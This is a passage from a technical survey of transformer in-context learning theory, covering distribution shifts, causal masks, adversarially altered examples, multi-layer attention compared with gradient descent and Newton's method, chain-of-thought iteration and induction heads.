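The largest input with label 1 is a good estimate of θ and is typically off by about 1/M. The head's output approaches this estimate when λ and μ are large and in the right proportion. For example, with inputs 0.1, 0.3, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.9 and θ = 0.5, the head outputs 0.40 when λ = 4.5 and μ = 5. When both are ten times as large, it outputs 0.45, the largest input with label 1.

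Le and colleagues prove that training does this in two steps, provided that μ is already large at the start. The ratio λ/μ first settles near the value at which even an input close to 1 with label 0 can't outweigh the examples just below the threshold. Then both numbers grow without limit, with μ proportional to t^(1/4) after training time t. The error on infinitely long prompts falls at least as fast as t^(−1/4), so a guaranteed tenfold improvement takes 10,000 times as much training. For n pretraining prompts with N examples each, the error on a new prompt is of order

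1/min(n, N) + 1/M,

up to logarithms and for thresholds away from the lower end of the pretraining range. If the pretraining prompts are short, the guarantee doesn't improve beyond 1/N, however long the test prompt is.

Chen and colleagues found such concentrated attention suboptimal for regression with noisy labels. This attention pattern works here because the labels are exact and only the examples next to the threshold help locate it.

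### Prompts that mix several tasks

So far, all examples in a prompt have followed the same rule. In a mixture of linear regressions, each example follows one of several task vectors, and the prompt does not indicate which one. If the vectors are 3 and −1 in one dimension and equally likely, a query of 2 has the label 6 or −2. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average, 2, although this label never occurs.

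Jin and colleagues construct a deep transformer that runs the expectation–maximisation algorithm on such prompts. The algorithm alternates between estimating the probability that each example belongs to each group and refitting each group's vector, here by several gradient steps. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian with identity covariance and that the vectors are far apart compared with the label noise. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the transformer's prediction is within about √(d/N) of the best prediction.

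The algorithm may be unnecessary for this purpose. As the prompt grows, g tends to the average of the task vectors, so a single linear attention layer with P close to the identity also approaches the best prediction. The differences between the groups act as extra noise, much like the nonlinear part of a single-index target. Separating the groups matters when one wants to recover the individual vectors. For example, when the vectors β and −β are equally likely, the best prediction is zero, but the constructed transformer still recovers β. Its error in estimating β is of order √(d/N) when the groups are well separated and (d/N)^(1/4) when they are not.

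Jin and colleagues trained four-layer transformers whose errors on mixtures of up to 20 vectors were comparable to, and sometimes lower than, those of expectation–maximisation. But the researchers drew the task vectors once and kept them fixed, so the transformers could have stored the vectors in their weights rather than estimated them from the prompt.

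## Assumptions about the prompts and their data

Most of the results so far assume that the inputs of every prompt come from one fixed distribution, that the examples within a prompt are independent and follow a single task, and that nobody has altered the examples. Most also assume that each label shares a token with its input. Real prompts can break all of these assumptions. When a result fails without one of them, either the proof needed the assumption for a calculation or the layer itself predicts badly without it.

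### A fixed input distribution

A linear attention layer multiplies g, the average of the products yᵢxᵢ, by the same matrix P in every prompt. P can replace the inverse of the prompt's own covariance S only if S is about the same in every prompt. A fixed input distribution guarantees this for long prompts. It also allows the whole loss to be written in terms of one matrix Λ in the training proofs.

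Zhang and colleagues work out what happens under covariate shift, when the test inputs have a different covariance Λ_test. In a long test prompt, g is close to Λ_test w, and after pretraining on long prompts, P is close to Λ⁻¹. The prediction is therefore

ŷ ≈ x_queryᵀ Λ⁻¹ Λ_test w,

which is correct for every task and query only if Λ_test = Λ. Suppose all inputs at test, including the query, are twice as large as in pretraining. The labels double too, so each product yᵢxᵢ quadruples, and the prediction is four times the correct answer. Least squares avoids this error because it computes its inverse from the prompt's own inputs, and that inverse shrinks by the same factor of four.

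Changing the relative variances of the input components causes similar errors. If two components had variances 4 and 1 in pretraining but have variances 1 and 4 at test, the layer multiplies the first component of w by 1/4 and the second by 4. For the task vector w = (1, 3) and the query (2, 1), it predicts 12.5 instead of the correct 5.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) derives the layer's expected error for any Gaussian test covariance. Take noiseless labels, identity covariance in pretraining, and equally long prompts in pretraining and at test. If the test inputs are c times as large, the error as a share of the variance of the correct answer works out to

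1 − 2αc² + αc⁴, with α = N/(N + d + 1).

For d = 20 and N = 40, the layer's squared error is 34% of the error from always answering zero when the inputs are the same size as in training, 71% when they are half as large, and about 620% when they are twice as large. For any d and N, the layer does worse than always answering zero once the inputs are more than 41% larger than in training.

Softmax attention also predicts incorrectly when the input covariance shifts from Λ in training to Λ_test at test time. In an infinitely long prompt with Gaussian inputs, the softmax layer predicts v wᵀΛ_test A x_query. If vA = Λ⁻¹, which is correct without a shift, the prediction is again four times the correct answer when all the test inputs are doubled.

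Pretraining on varied inputs does not solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues draw a new diagonal covariance matrix for every pretraining prompt, and gradient flow still converges to a global minimum from the same kind of structured start. The convergence proof therefore doesn't require a fixed input distribution, but accurate prediction does, because the layer applies the same P to every prompt. For long prompts, the entry of P for a direction whose variance λ changes from prompt to prompt is E[λ²]/E[λ³]. If λ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, these moments are 2 and 6, and the entry is 1/3. In a prompt with variance λ, the layer then recovers λ/3 times that component of w, which averages to one third of its true value.

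No other fixed matrix would give a lower error here. With P = pI, the expected squared error per direction is 1 − 4p + 6p², which is lowest, at 1/3, when p = 1/3. Setting p = 1 would make the average prediction correct but raise the error to 3, because the layer would overshoot badly on prompts with large variances. GPT-2-style transformers, which have many layers, perform better under such shifts.

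### Shifts in the task and the query

Zhang and colleagues distinguish covariate shift from two milder changes. In a task shift, the test labels follow a different kind of rule from the pretraining labels. In a query shift, the query comes from a different distribution than the examples.

Task shifts cause little error in long prompts. If the inputs have the same covariance Λ as in pretraining, the implicit estimate Pg approaches w as the prompt grows, for any fixed vector w, even one that was unlikely in pretraining. Label noise averages out, and for nonlinear labels the layer approaches the best linear fit. These results depend on pretraining with task vectors that vary in every direction. With a fixed pool of fewer than d tasks, as in the model of Lu and colleagues, the layer discards part of a new task vector.

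Query shifts do little harm because Pg doesn't depend on the query. If only the query doubles, the prediction and the correct answer both double. In a short prompt, the query may be orthogonal to every example's input. With Λ = I, all scores and the prediction are then zero. Garg and colleagues also observed this in trained transformers. Zero is a reasonable prediction here because the examples contain no information about w in the query's direction, and ridge regression would also predict zero.

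### Softmax attention on unfamiliar inputs

Huang and colleagues studied a softmax layer that looks up the query among a fixed set of J orthonormal vectors and returns its label. In September 2026, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, calculated how such a layer behaves when the test inputs come from a different set of J orthonormal vectors. Their formula for the attention scores corresponds to the key-query matrix

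A = a (VVᵀ − v̄v̄ᵀ),

where the columns of V are the training vectors, v̄ is the sum of those vectors divided by √J, and a is a positive number that grows as training continues. VVᵀ projects onto the span of the training vectors. The direction v̄ drops out because every training vector has the same component along it. A weight in this direction would add the same amount to all of a query's scores, and the softmax ignores such a constant.

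The layer tolerates small shifts, but it fails completely in two cases. If the test vectors are all orthogonal to the training vectors, every score is zero. The layer then gives every label the same weight, which Deng and colleagues compare to random guessing. The error is (1 − 1/J) times the variance of the correct answer, which is nearly the error from always answering zero. The same happens when the test vectors span the same space as the training vectors and the query equals v̄, since Av̄ = 0.

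Even reversing the sign of one input vector can be enough to make the lookup fail. Suppose the layer trains on (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the test prompts use (1, 0) and (0, −1). The query (1, 0) then has a score of a/2 with both test vectors, so the layer averages their labels. With many training vectors, reversing one of them matters much less. Doubling all the inputs ruins the linear layer's predictions but doesn't harm this lookup, because it quadruples every score and so puts even more weight on the correct label.

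The formula gives the trained layer's actual attention scores, so the layer itself fails in these ways. However, the formula assumes orthonormal inputs and a single layer.

Deng and colleagues also fine-tune the layer on the shifted vectors and then test it on the original ones. Fine-tuning can make its performance there either worse or better. In simulations with two vectors, one stayed the same and the other changed so that its dot product with its original version was γ. Performance on the original task fell when γ was close to −1 and improved when γ was positive or only slightly negative.

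### Independent examples

When examples are independent, the chance differences between S and Λ shrink at a known rate as the prompt grows, and the formulas for the best P depend on this rate. But successive items in a real text tend to resemble each other. *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) extends the solvable linear attention model to such data. The inputs are Gaussian, and K_ab is the correlation between the inputs of examples a and b.

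If the query is independent of the examples, a correlated prompt has the same error as a shorter prompt of independent examples. With labels that have variance 1 before noise, the effective context length is

N_eff = N (1 + σ²) / (R + σ²), with R = (1/N) Σ_a Σ_b K_ab².

For independent examples R is 1, and any correlation makes it larger. The formula follows from the scatter of g. In high dimensions, chance differences between S and Λ contribute an amount proportional to R/N instead of 1/N. The label noise is still independent between examples, so it contributes σ²/N as before.

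The table gives the effective length of a prompt with 100 examples when the correlation is r between neighbours, r² between examples two places apart, and so on.

| Correlation r | No label noise | Noise as large as the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 20 |

At least in the noiseless column, this loss occurs because the layer's fixed P doesn't adapt to the covariance of the particular prompt. The data don't cause it, since least squares recovers w exactly from any d linearly independent inputs, however correlated they are.

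The proof requires R to stay bounded as the prompt grows. If the correlations extend over a fixed fraction of the prompt, adding examples hardly increases N_eff, and the calculation can fail. Letey and colleagues leave that case open.

In real text, the last item usually resembles the ones just before it. Correlating the query with its context as well reduced the error, modestly for linear attention and much more for softmax attention, because an example close to the query has a label close to the right answer. One proposed explanation for this "architectural mismatch" is that softmax attention can concentrate on the most informative examples, while linear attention compresses the prompt into averages. Theories that assume independent examples therefore leave out an advantage of softmax attention that should matter for language.

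### One task per prompt

If all examples follow the same w, the layer can pool them in one sum. The mixtures that Jin and colleagues studied break this assumption without making the layer's predictions much worse, because the query could belong to any of the tasks and the average was the best prediction. That reasoning doesn't apply when a prompt presents one task after another and the query belongs to a particular one. Li, Ding and Hu analysed such prompts in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (May 2026).

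They give a linear attention layer T tasks in sequence, each with M examples and its own query. Without a mask, the layer pools the examples of all tasks, including those that come after the query. With a causal mask, which hides later tokens, it averages over the tasks up to that point. After t tasks with many examples each, its estimate is close to

(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_t) / t.

The distance between this average and the current task vector w_t is a bias that longer prompts don't remove. If the task vectors are independent and the inputs have identity covariance, the resulting error is a fraction 1 − 1/t of the variance of the correct answer, or 50% for the second task and 80% for the fifth. If the tasks are similar, the bias is small and the earlier examples help by reducing random scatter.

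This failure occurs in a layer pretrained on prompts with a single task and no positional information. The analysis doesn't determine what a layer could learn from prompts that contain several tasks.

The paper's measure of forgetting is the squared difference between the prediction for a task's query right after that task and the prediction for the same query at the end of the prompt. It can be positive even when the prediction has become more accurate. For example, if three one-dimensional tasks have w = 0, 3 and 3, the estimate is 1.5 after the second task and 2 at the end. The estimate has moved towards the correct value of 3, but the change still counts as forgetting.

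Li and colleagues also tested the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on prompts with M examples of sentiment classification followed by M examples of news classification. With M = 1, accuracy on the news task was 58.0% with the sentiment example and 73.6% without it. With M = 19, the deficit had disappeared, with accuracy at 68.4% with the sentiment examples and 66.8% without them. Li and colleagues attribute the recovery to reduced variance. But in their formula for dissimilar tasks, the bias remains at any M, so the recovery suggests that this model separates the tasks to some extent.

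When the final query returned to the sentiment task, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 47.2% with M = 1 and from 92.2% to 53.6% with M = 19. Averaging over tasks could cause such a drop, but so could a tendency to continue with the most recent task.

### Inputs and labels in separate tokens

The theory usually puts xᵢ and yᵢ in one column of the matrix E, but in text a question and its answer are in different tokens. Giving them separate columns, (xᵢ, 0) and (0, yᵢ), prevents a single linear attention layer without positional information from learning in context. The layer uses the examples only through E Eᵀ, which sums products of entries from the same column. No column contains both an input and a label, so the products yᵢxᵢ never appear, and g drops out of the layer's output. The remaining terms contain the labels twice or not at all, so they are the same for w and −w, and the best layer outputs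 zero.

*Theoretical Understanding of In-Context Learning in Shallow Transformers with Unstructured Data* (Xing, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for softmax attention, assuming bounded key-query weights and no positional information. Under these assumptions, the error of the best single layer stays above a constant no matter how long the prompt is, with or without a causal mask. The softmax layer can compare the query with the inputs, but the tokens that hold those inputs have a zero in place of the label.

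A second layer solves the problem if the network also has some information about order. Without a mask or positional encodings, attention treats the prompt as an unordered collection of tokens. Exchanging the labels of two examples would leave the output unchanged, so additional layers can't help. A causal mask breaks this symmetry. Xing and colleagues show how, with a first layer that simply gives each token the average of itself and all earlier tokens. Afterwards the first two label tokens contain

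(½x₁, 1½y₁) and (¼x₁ + ¼x₂, ¼y₁ + 1¼y₂).

Inputs and labels now share tokens, and the matching products yᵢxᵢ outweigh the mismatched ones over the whole prompt. A linear attention layer can then perform its gradient step on these tokens.

The construction uses examples very inefficiently. Its error for D examples is of order √(d / log D), so halving the error requires raising D to the fourth power. Trained networks do much better. With d = 5 and 30 examples, the loss of two-layer networks with a mask fell quickly as the number of examples grew, even when Xing and colleagues kept the first layer's attention uniform and trained everything else.

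Trainable positional encodings, which add a learned vector to each token according to its place in the prompt, improved the predictions further. With them, the first layer learned to match each label with its own input. Each label token attended about equally to itself and to the token just before it, which approximately paired the separate tokens. The one-layer theory can therefore model the second layer of such a network. A drawback of these encodings is that test prompts longer than those in pretraining have extra positions whose vectors were never adjusted by training.

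### Causal masks

Language models that generate text use a causal mask in every layer, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The theory of a single layer can omit the mask because the query comes last and attends to every example. The mask matters with several layers because later layers use the updated examples, and each example is updated using only itself and the examples before it.

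Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, compare causal attention with prefix attention, in which all the examples can attend to each other. They stack linear attention layers with the gradient-step weights of von Oswald and colleagues. With prefix attention, each layer takes one more gradient step on the whole prompt, and the prediction converges to least squares as the number of layers grows. With causal attention, each position j has its own weight vector ω_j, and after many layers these vectors satisfy

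ω_{j+1} = ω_j + (y_{j+1} − ω_j·x_{j+1}) x_{j+1} / ‖x_{j+1}‖², with ω₀ = 0.

This is online gradient descent, which uses each example once. Each step fits the newest example exactly but can spoil the fit to earlier ones, so the order of the examples matters. The earlier prompt had inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), labels 2, −1 and 1, and the query (1, 2). In this order, the final vector is (2, −1), which gives the correct answer of 0. Swapping the last two examples gives a final vector of (1.5, −1) and a prediction of −0.5.

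Ding and colleagues argue that the causal stack may not reach the least-squares solution even with unlimited examples, because the step size never decreases. This is an obstacle when the labels are noisy, since the last step always fits the newest example's noise. Without noise, and with inputs that have no preferred direction, the causal stack does converge, but slowly, because each step removes on average a fraction 1/d of the remaining squared error. For d = 16, about 8% of the initial error is left after 40 examples, whereas least squares is exact after 16. In their simulations, convergence was similarly slow for inputs with mean zero and worse for inputs with a nonzero mean.

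The argument covers only one choice of weights, and training a causal network might produce better ones. In experiments, training narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Softmax transformers with 24 layers had a squared error of 0.016 on linear regression with causal attention and 0.0025 with prefix attention. The experiments also compared pairs of pretrained T5 language models that differed only in their attention. On the benchmark MMLU with five examples per prompt, the smallest pair scored 28.0% with causal attention and 28.8% with prefix attention, and the largest pair scored 30.5% and 39.5%.

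Least squares doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so sensitivity to order is another sign of the mask's effect. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) found that causal models were more sensitive to order than prefix models on MMLU and the sentiment benchmark SST-5, and suggested that the mask was the cause.

### Altered examples

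The pretraining loss averages over prompts whose examples all follow the rule, so it doesn't penalise a layer for relying too much on any one example. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves that replacing a single example can move the prediction of a one-layer linear model to any value. This holds with probability one over the random inputs, at every point in training, including the end. Either the input or the label of the replacement example can still come from the ordinary distribution.

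The gradient step itself causes this failure, because each example adds its label times its score to the sum, and nothing limits the size of that contribution or removes outliers. Longer prompts reduce one example's share but don't cap it. Least squares has the same weakness, so the failure doesn't come from approximating least squares poorly. A softmax head with v = 1 is partly protected because its prediction always lies within the range of the labels. An altered input alone can't push the prediction outside the original range, though an altered label can. A pair of heads with opposite signs lacks this protection.

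Anwar and colleagues show experimentally that GPT-2-style transformers trained on linear regression are also vulnerable. Training them on altered prompts, either from the start or during fine-tuning, made them considerably more robust, even when more examples were altered than in training. For data from Gaussian mixtures, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reports that such training can make linear transformers optimal robust learners.

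### Dropping several assumptions together

The work above mostly relaxes one assumption at a time. *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, October 2025) drops three together: the linear relation between inputs and labels, the paired tokens, and the match between pretraining and test distributions.

The data are sequences of key words. Each word has a topic, such as "name" or "occupation", and a class number that links related words. For example, "Einstein" and "scientist" belong to different topics but share a class. In pretraining, a one-layer softmax transformer fills in masked words from sequences in which all the available topics are equally common. The correct answer to a test query is always a word from one particular topic, and the sequences in the prompt indicate which one.

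Song and colleagues prove that without context, the layer predicts the right class but does no better than chance on the topic, so with ten topics it gets the topic right one time in ten. With suitable context, it predicts both correctly. The context sequences shift the prediction towards their topic, while the query's own sequence has the largest weight and determines the class. Given "Einstein" and some examples of people with their occupations, the layer would predict "scientist".

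This result needs different assumptions. The attention weights are fixed in advance and depend only on position, so training adjusts only the value matrix. That matrix treats topic and class separately, and the sequences are infinitely long. The class numbers in the word codes already link "Einstein" to "scientist", so the layer only has to recognise a topic, whereas in regression it must estimate an unknown rule from the examples.

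A second theorem covers more general data but not the transformer itself. It assumes that a hidden concept generates each sequence and that a predictor computes exact probabilities from its pretraining data and the prompt. The theorem gives conditions under which this predictor's most likely answer matches that of a predictor given the true concept. One condition is that the prompt contains more than 9s²/D² examples, where D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence measuring how much the true concept's sequences differ from those of the other concepts, and s² bounds the variance of the evidence from one sequence. With s = 1 and D = 0.5, the prompt needs more than 36 examples, and doubling D lowers this threshold to 9. Another condition is that the true concept is, on average, closer to the pretraining tasks than any other concept is, so the theorem doesn't cover a task unlike anything in pretraining.

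## What deeper transformers do on the same problems

A single linear attention layer multiplies the gradient by the same matrix P in every prompt, whereas least squares uses the inverse of S, the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the prompt's examples. Additional layers can bring the result closer to least squares because each one works on tokens that earlier layers have changed.

### Several layers as several gradient steps

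If every layer changes only the labels, each one takes a gradient step on what the previous steps left unfitted. With noiseless labels, the distance between the implicit estimate ω and the true task vector w changes from layer to layer according to

ω_{ℓ+1} − w = (I − P_ℓ S)(ω_ℓ − w).

For the earlier prompt with inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and w = (2, −1), S has eigenvalues 1 and 1/3. A step size of 1.5 multiplies the error along the two eigenvectors by −0.5 and 0.5, so each layer halves the distance to w. No other constant step size guarantees a faster decrease.

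Ahn and colleagues ask which matrices P_ℓ minimise the pretraining loss. For two layers with symmetric matrices, they prove that there is a global minimum at which both matrices are diagonal. For more layers, they prove only that, if the task vectors have covariance Λ⁻¹, some networks with P_ℓ = a_ℓΛ⁻¹ have an arbitrarily small loss gradient. Such a point need not be a minimum, and the loss can have several critical points. However, in three-layer networks trained with d = 5 and 20 examples, the loss fell almost to zero and all three matrices approached multiples of Λ⁻¹.

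A layer can also change the inputs, and trained networks do this. Von Oswald and colleagues found that linear networks with K layers generally beat K steps of plain gradient descent. The networks' predictions closely matched those of GD++, a variant in which each layer takes a gradient step and also replaces every input x, including the query, with (I − γS)x. This shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they vary most. In the example, γ = 0.3 changes the eigenvalues of S from 1 and 1/3 to 0.49 and 0.27. These are closer in relative size, so a single step size suits both directions better. The next step, with size 2.63, leaves 29% of the remaining error instead of 50%.

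The match held for a two-layer network that applies the same weights twice. It also held for a five-layer network, with a separate step size and γ for each layer. When Ahn and colleagues let their three-layer networks change the inputs, the step sizes grew from the first layer to the last, as they do in the example. Because the correction I − γS comes from the prompt, a deeper linear network can adapt to the covariance of each prompt, which a single layer can't do.

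Since the best separate matrices appear to be multiples of one another, it might seem harmless to use the same matrix P in every layer. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proves that this can change the form of the solution. For two layers, d = 2 and inputs and task vectors with identity covariance, the best shared P is diagonal for prompts with fewer than 15 examples. From 15 examples on, it also has a skew-symmetric part, which rotates the gradient. The worked example shows how a rotation can help. With

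```
P = ⎡ 1.5   −0.87 ⎤
    ⎣ 0.87   1.5  ⎦
```

the first estimate is (1.5, 0.87), which is further from w than the unrotated estimate (1.5, 0). But the second step lands on (2, −1), up to rounding, whereas two unrotated steps leave a quarter of the error. A fixed rotation can't be this accurate in every prompt, though it can lower the average error. In Ott's numerical experiments, the context length at which the rotation appears rises with d and falls with the number of layers.

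### Error against depth

Newton's method can solve the same problem in far fewer steps. The iterative version starts from a rough guess M₀ at the inverse of S and improves it by

M_{k+1} = 2M_k − M_k S M_k.

The estimate of the task vector is M_k times the average of the products yᵢxᵢ. Each iteration squares the remaining error matrix: I − M_{k+1}S = (I − M_k S)². If M₀ is the step size times the identity, k iterations give exactly the result of 2ᵏ gradient steps. In the worked example, a network that performed one step or one iteration per layer, after a first gradient step, would have these errors:

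| Layer | Error left by gradient descent | Error left by Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0039 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.000015 |

This difference can be used to test which kind of method a trained transformer resembles. On a logarithmic scale, the error of gradient descent falls along a straight line as layers are added. If each layer performed ten gradient steps, the line would be steeper but still straight. A fixed preconditioner would also leave it straight. The error of Newton's method curves downwards, because the number of correct digits doubles with every iteration.

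Fu, Chen and colleagues ran this test in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023). They used a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers and eight heads per layer, and prompts of up to 40 noiseless examples with d = 20. After training, they froze the network and fitted a new linear readout to each layer's output, which gave 12 predictions per prompt. For each layer, they then looked for the number of Newton iterations and the number of gradient steps whose errors best matched that layer's errors.

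Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match the layers grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers essentially computed least squares. The same analysis of an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes the examples one at a time, found no improvement from layer to layer, so the readouts don't produce this pattern in every network.

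A second test used inputs whose variance was 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half, with new random directions for every prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on these prompts. The transformer's final predictions still matched those of about 21 Newton iterations, the same number as for inputs that vary equally in all directions. A fixed preconditioner can't explain this, because the directions it would have to correct change with every prompt.

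Fu and colleagues conclude only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, which uses the curvature of the squared error. Another such method, BFGS, matched the layers about as well as Newton's. They also note that a variant of gradient descent can reach second-order rates. The input correction in GD++ may be how, since it replaces S with (I − γS)S(I − γS), so the highest power of S can triple with each layer. That power rises by one per step in plain gradient descent and roughly doubles per iteration in Newton's method. The evidence therefore counts against plain gradient descent and fixed preconditioners, but not against the curvature-corrected descent that von Oswald and colleagues found in linear networks.

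The paper also proves that a transformer with k + 8 layers can perform k Newton iterations. The trained network can't be using this construction, because it would allow a 12-layer network only four iterations and it uses unmasked attention with a different activation function in place of the softmax. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) gives constructions that approximate least squares and ridge regression, and shows that logarithmically many layers are enough for near-optimal predictions on noisy linear data. These results show that deep transformers can solve such problems in principle, but they don't identify the method that training finds.

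Trained transformers also stop improving long before an exact algorithm would. Liu, Grogan and colleagues report in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that the squared error levels off at about 10⁻⁵, even when the examples determine the answer completely. Simple gradient descent reaches an error nine orders of magnitude smaller. One more exact Newton iteration would reduce an error of 10⁻⁵ to roughly 10⁻¹⁰, so the last layers' computation, whatever it is, is only approximate. Fu and colleagues suggest that the error levels off because, once it is tiny, reducing it further barely lowers the training loss. Liu and colleagues also found a more basic obstacle, the difficulty transformers had in learning even to multiply numbers entry by entry with high precision.

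### One layer used repeatedly as a chain of thought

A language model can also gain computation by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, which is known as chain of thought. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, model this with a single linear attention layer that outputs an estimate of the whole task vector. Each new estimate joins the prompt as an extra token, and the layer runs again:

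ω_{t+1} = ω_t + P(g − Sω_t), with ω₀ = 0,

where g is again the average of the products yᵢxᵢ. Only P is trained, and pretraining asks for the best estimate after a single step. The training data consist of k tasks with one prompt each. After t steps on a noiseless test prompt, the error is (I − PS)ᵗw.

A matrix P that gives a low error after one step may give a high error after many. If PS equals 2.2 in some direction, each step multiplies the error in that direction by −1.2. This may have little effect on the average error after one step, but it eventually dominates. Takanami and Pehlevan calculate how many pretraining tasks prevent this growth. For noiseless labels and large d, their formulas give the following values, where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

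| Examples per prompt | Tasks needed for stability | Error after many steps, with k = 10d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5d | 6d | levels off at 0.56 |
| 0.8d | 18d | grows without limit |
| 2d | 3.5d | falls to zero |
| 4d | 1.6d | falls to zero |

With 0.5d examples, the prompt doesn't determine w, and more computation can't supply the missing information. With 0.8d examples, the prompt contains more information, but the result after many steps is much worse, because the steps are most sensitive to errors in P when the prompt has about d examples. Even with unlimited pretraining tasks, each step multiplies the error in the slowest direction that the examples cover by 2√(Nd)/(N + d). This factor is 1 at N = d and smaller on either side, so near N = d a slightly wrong P can push it above 1, making the error grow with each step.

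When k is below the threshold, the error first falls and then rises, which Takanami and Pehlevan call overthinking. The best number of steps is inversely proportional to the distance between k and the threshold. At the threshold, the error falls only as one over the square root of the number of steps. Above the threshold and with more than d examples, the error falls exponentially. With unlimited tasks, each step eventually multiplies the squared error by about 0.64 when N = 4d and by 0.33 when N = 10d.

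A number of prompts proportional to d is enough here, whereas Lu and colleagues' layer needed on the order of d². This is probably because the training target for each prompt is all d entries of w instead of a single label.

The derivation of the threshold assumes a mathematical condition that Takanami and Pehlevan haven't proved, but the formulas agree closely with simulations. The researchers also trained complete linear and softmax attention layers with d = 50. Both showed decay, levelling off and overthinking roughly where predicted, although the softmax layer's error decayed more gradually. The intermediate steps in all these models are numerical estimates of w, so a written chain of reasoning can go wrong in ways that these models can't.

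### Why an induction head needs two layers

Some tasks need a second layer for a different reason. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives the example string "baebcabebdea", which ends in "a". The previous "a" was followed by "b", so the correct continuation is "b".

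One attention layer has difficulty with this because the needed information is spread over two tokens. The final "a" can easily give a high score to the earlier "a", but the value vector there contains only "a". The token to copy is the "b" after it, and nothing in that token's embedding indicates which letter came before. Two layers solve the problem as follows:

1. In the first layer, each token attends to the token just before it and stores a copy of that token's identity. The relevant "b" now carries the information "b, preceded by a".
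2. In the second layer, the final "a" looks for tokens that carry "preceded by a" and copies their own identity, "b".

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head per layer is enough for this, with no feed-forward part. The first layer can use only positions, and the second only similarity. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), two layers are also enough for a more general version that matches any fixed number of preceding tokens instead of one.

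A single layer could still succeed if it were large enough to store most of the sequence. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove how large it has to be. If the layer has h heads, embeddings with m entries and p bits of precision per number, then for sequences of length T

h · m · p ≥ cT

for some constant c > 0, even with an alphabet of three symbols. Two layers need only a constant number of heads and entries and about log T bits.

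The proof uses the layer to send messages between Alice, who has a list of bits, and Bob, who has a position in that list. They build a sequence by putting a marker before each bit, "?" at Bob's position and 0 everywhere else, and adding a "?" at the end. For the bits 1, 0, 1 and position 3, the sequence is 0 1 0 0 ? 1 ?. The induction task is to output the symbol that followed the previous "?", which is the bit at Bob's position.

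In one softmax layer, the update of the final token is a ratio of two sums over all tokens, and the bits and the markers contribute to these sums separately. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her bits without knowing Bob's position. She sends him the result, which takes about m numbers of p bits for each head. Bob then adds the contributions of the markers and reads off his bit. Since Alice's message must work for every position Bob might hold, it must contain at least as many bits as her list. The argument fails with two layers because the first layer mixes each bit with its marker before the second layer computes its sums.

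The theorem doesn't rule out that a wide single layer could solve the task on short sequences. With eight heads, 512 entries and 16 bits, h · m · p is about 65,000, so the bound applies only to sequences longer than some multiple of that. However, Sanford and colleagues cite experiments in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on this kind of task and two-layer transformers were not.

Regression prompts with separate tokens for inputs and labels present the same difficulty, and trained transformers solve it in a similar way. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on such prompts. Although it had two layers, it reached the loss of only one gradient step, and training took about ten times as long as with paired tokens. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output began to depend strongly on the neighbouring token and no other. They conclude that the first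 layer merges each input with its label and the second takes the gradient step. This worked only with a softmax in the first layer.

They also suggest that an induction head may be a special case of learning by gradient descent. If each token is an input represented by its own orthogonal vector, and the next token is its label, then a gradient step gives weight only to the labels of inputs that match the current token.

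### Trained transformers on unfamiliar prompts

The d² scaling of Lu and colleagues' error peak survives the added depth, but predictions on unfamiliar prompts change more.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett trained GPT-2-style transformers with d = 20 on prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples. Under moderate changes in the input covariance, these models were more accurate than a single linear layer, whose P can't adapt. Unlike least squares, they failed when the inputs became much larger than in training and lost accuracy sharply on prompts longer than those in training. The drop on longer prompts may come from the untrained encodings of later positions.

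Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, argue that matching an algorithm's accuracy doesn't show that a transformer has learned the algorithm. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), a 12-layer transformer was brittle when the regression targets shifted, unlike gradient descent. These results don't contradict Fu and colleagues, who compared the layers with Newton's method on prompts like those in training, because a network can approximate an algorithm closely on the range of numbers it was trained on and behave quite differently elsewhere. Least squares describes these transformers' predictions well only on familiar prompts.

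A shift in the task vectors isn't always harmful. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) pretrains transformers on task vectors from a cap of a sphere and varies the cap's angle. With short prompts, models trained on narrow caps were more accurate than least squares on tasks from the cap, because they had learned which tasks were likely, but they did worse outside it. Models trained on caps of 45° or more generalised somewhat beyond the cap. Outside the cap, they outperformed the predictor that is Bayes-optimal for the pretraining tasks, which they could do only because they had not learned it exactly.

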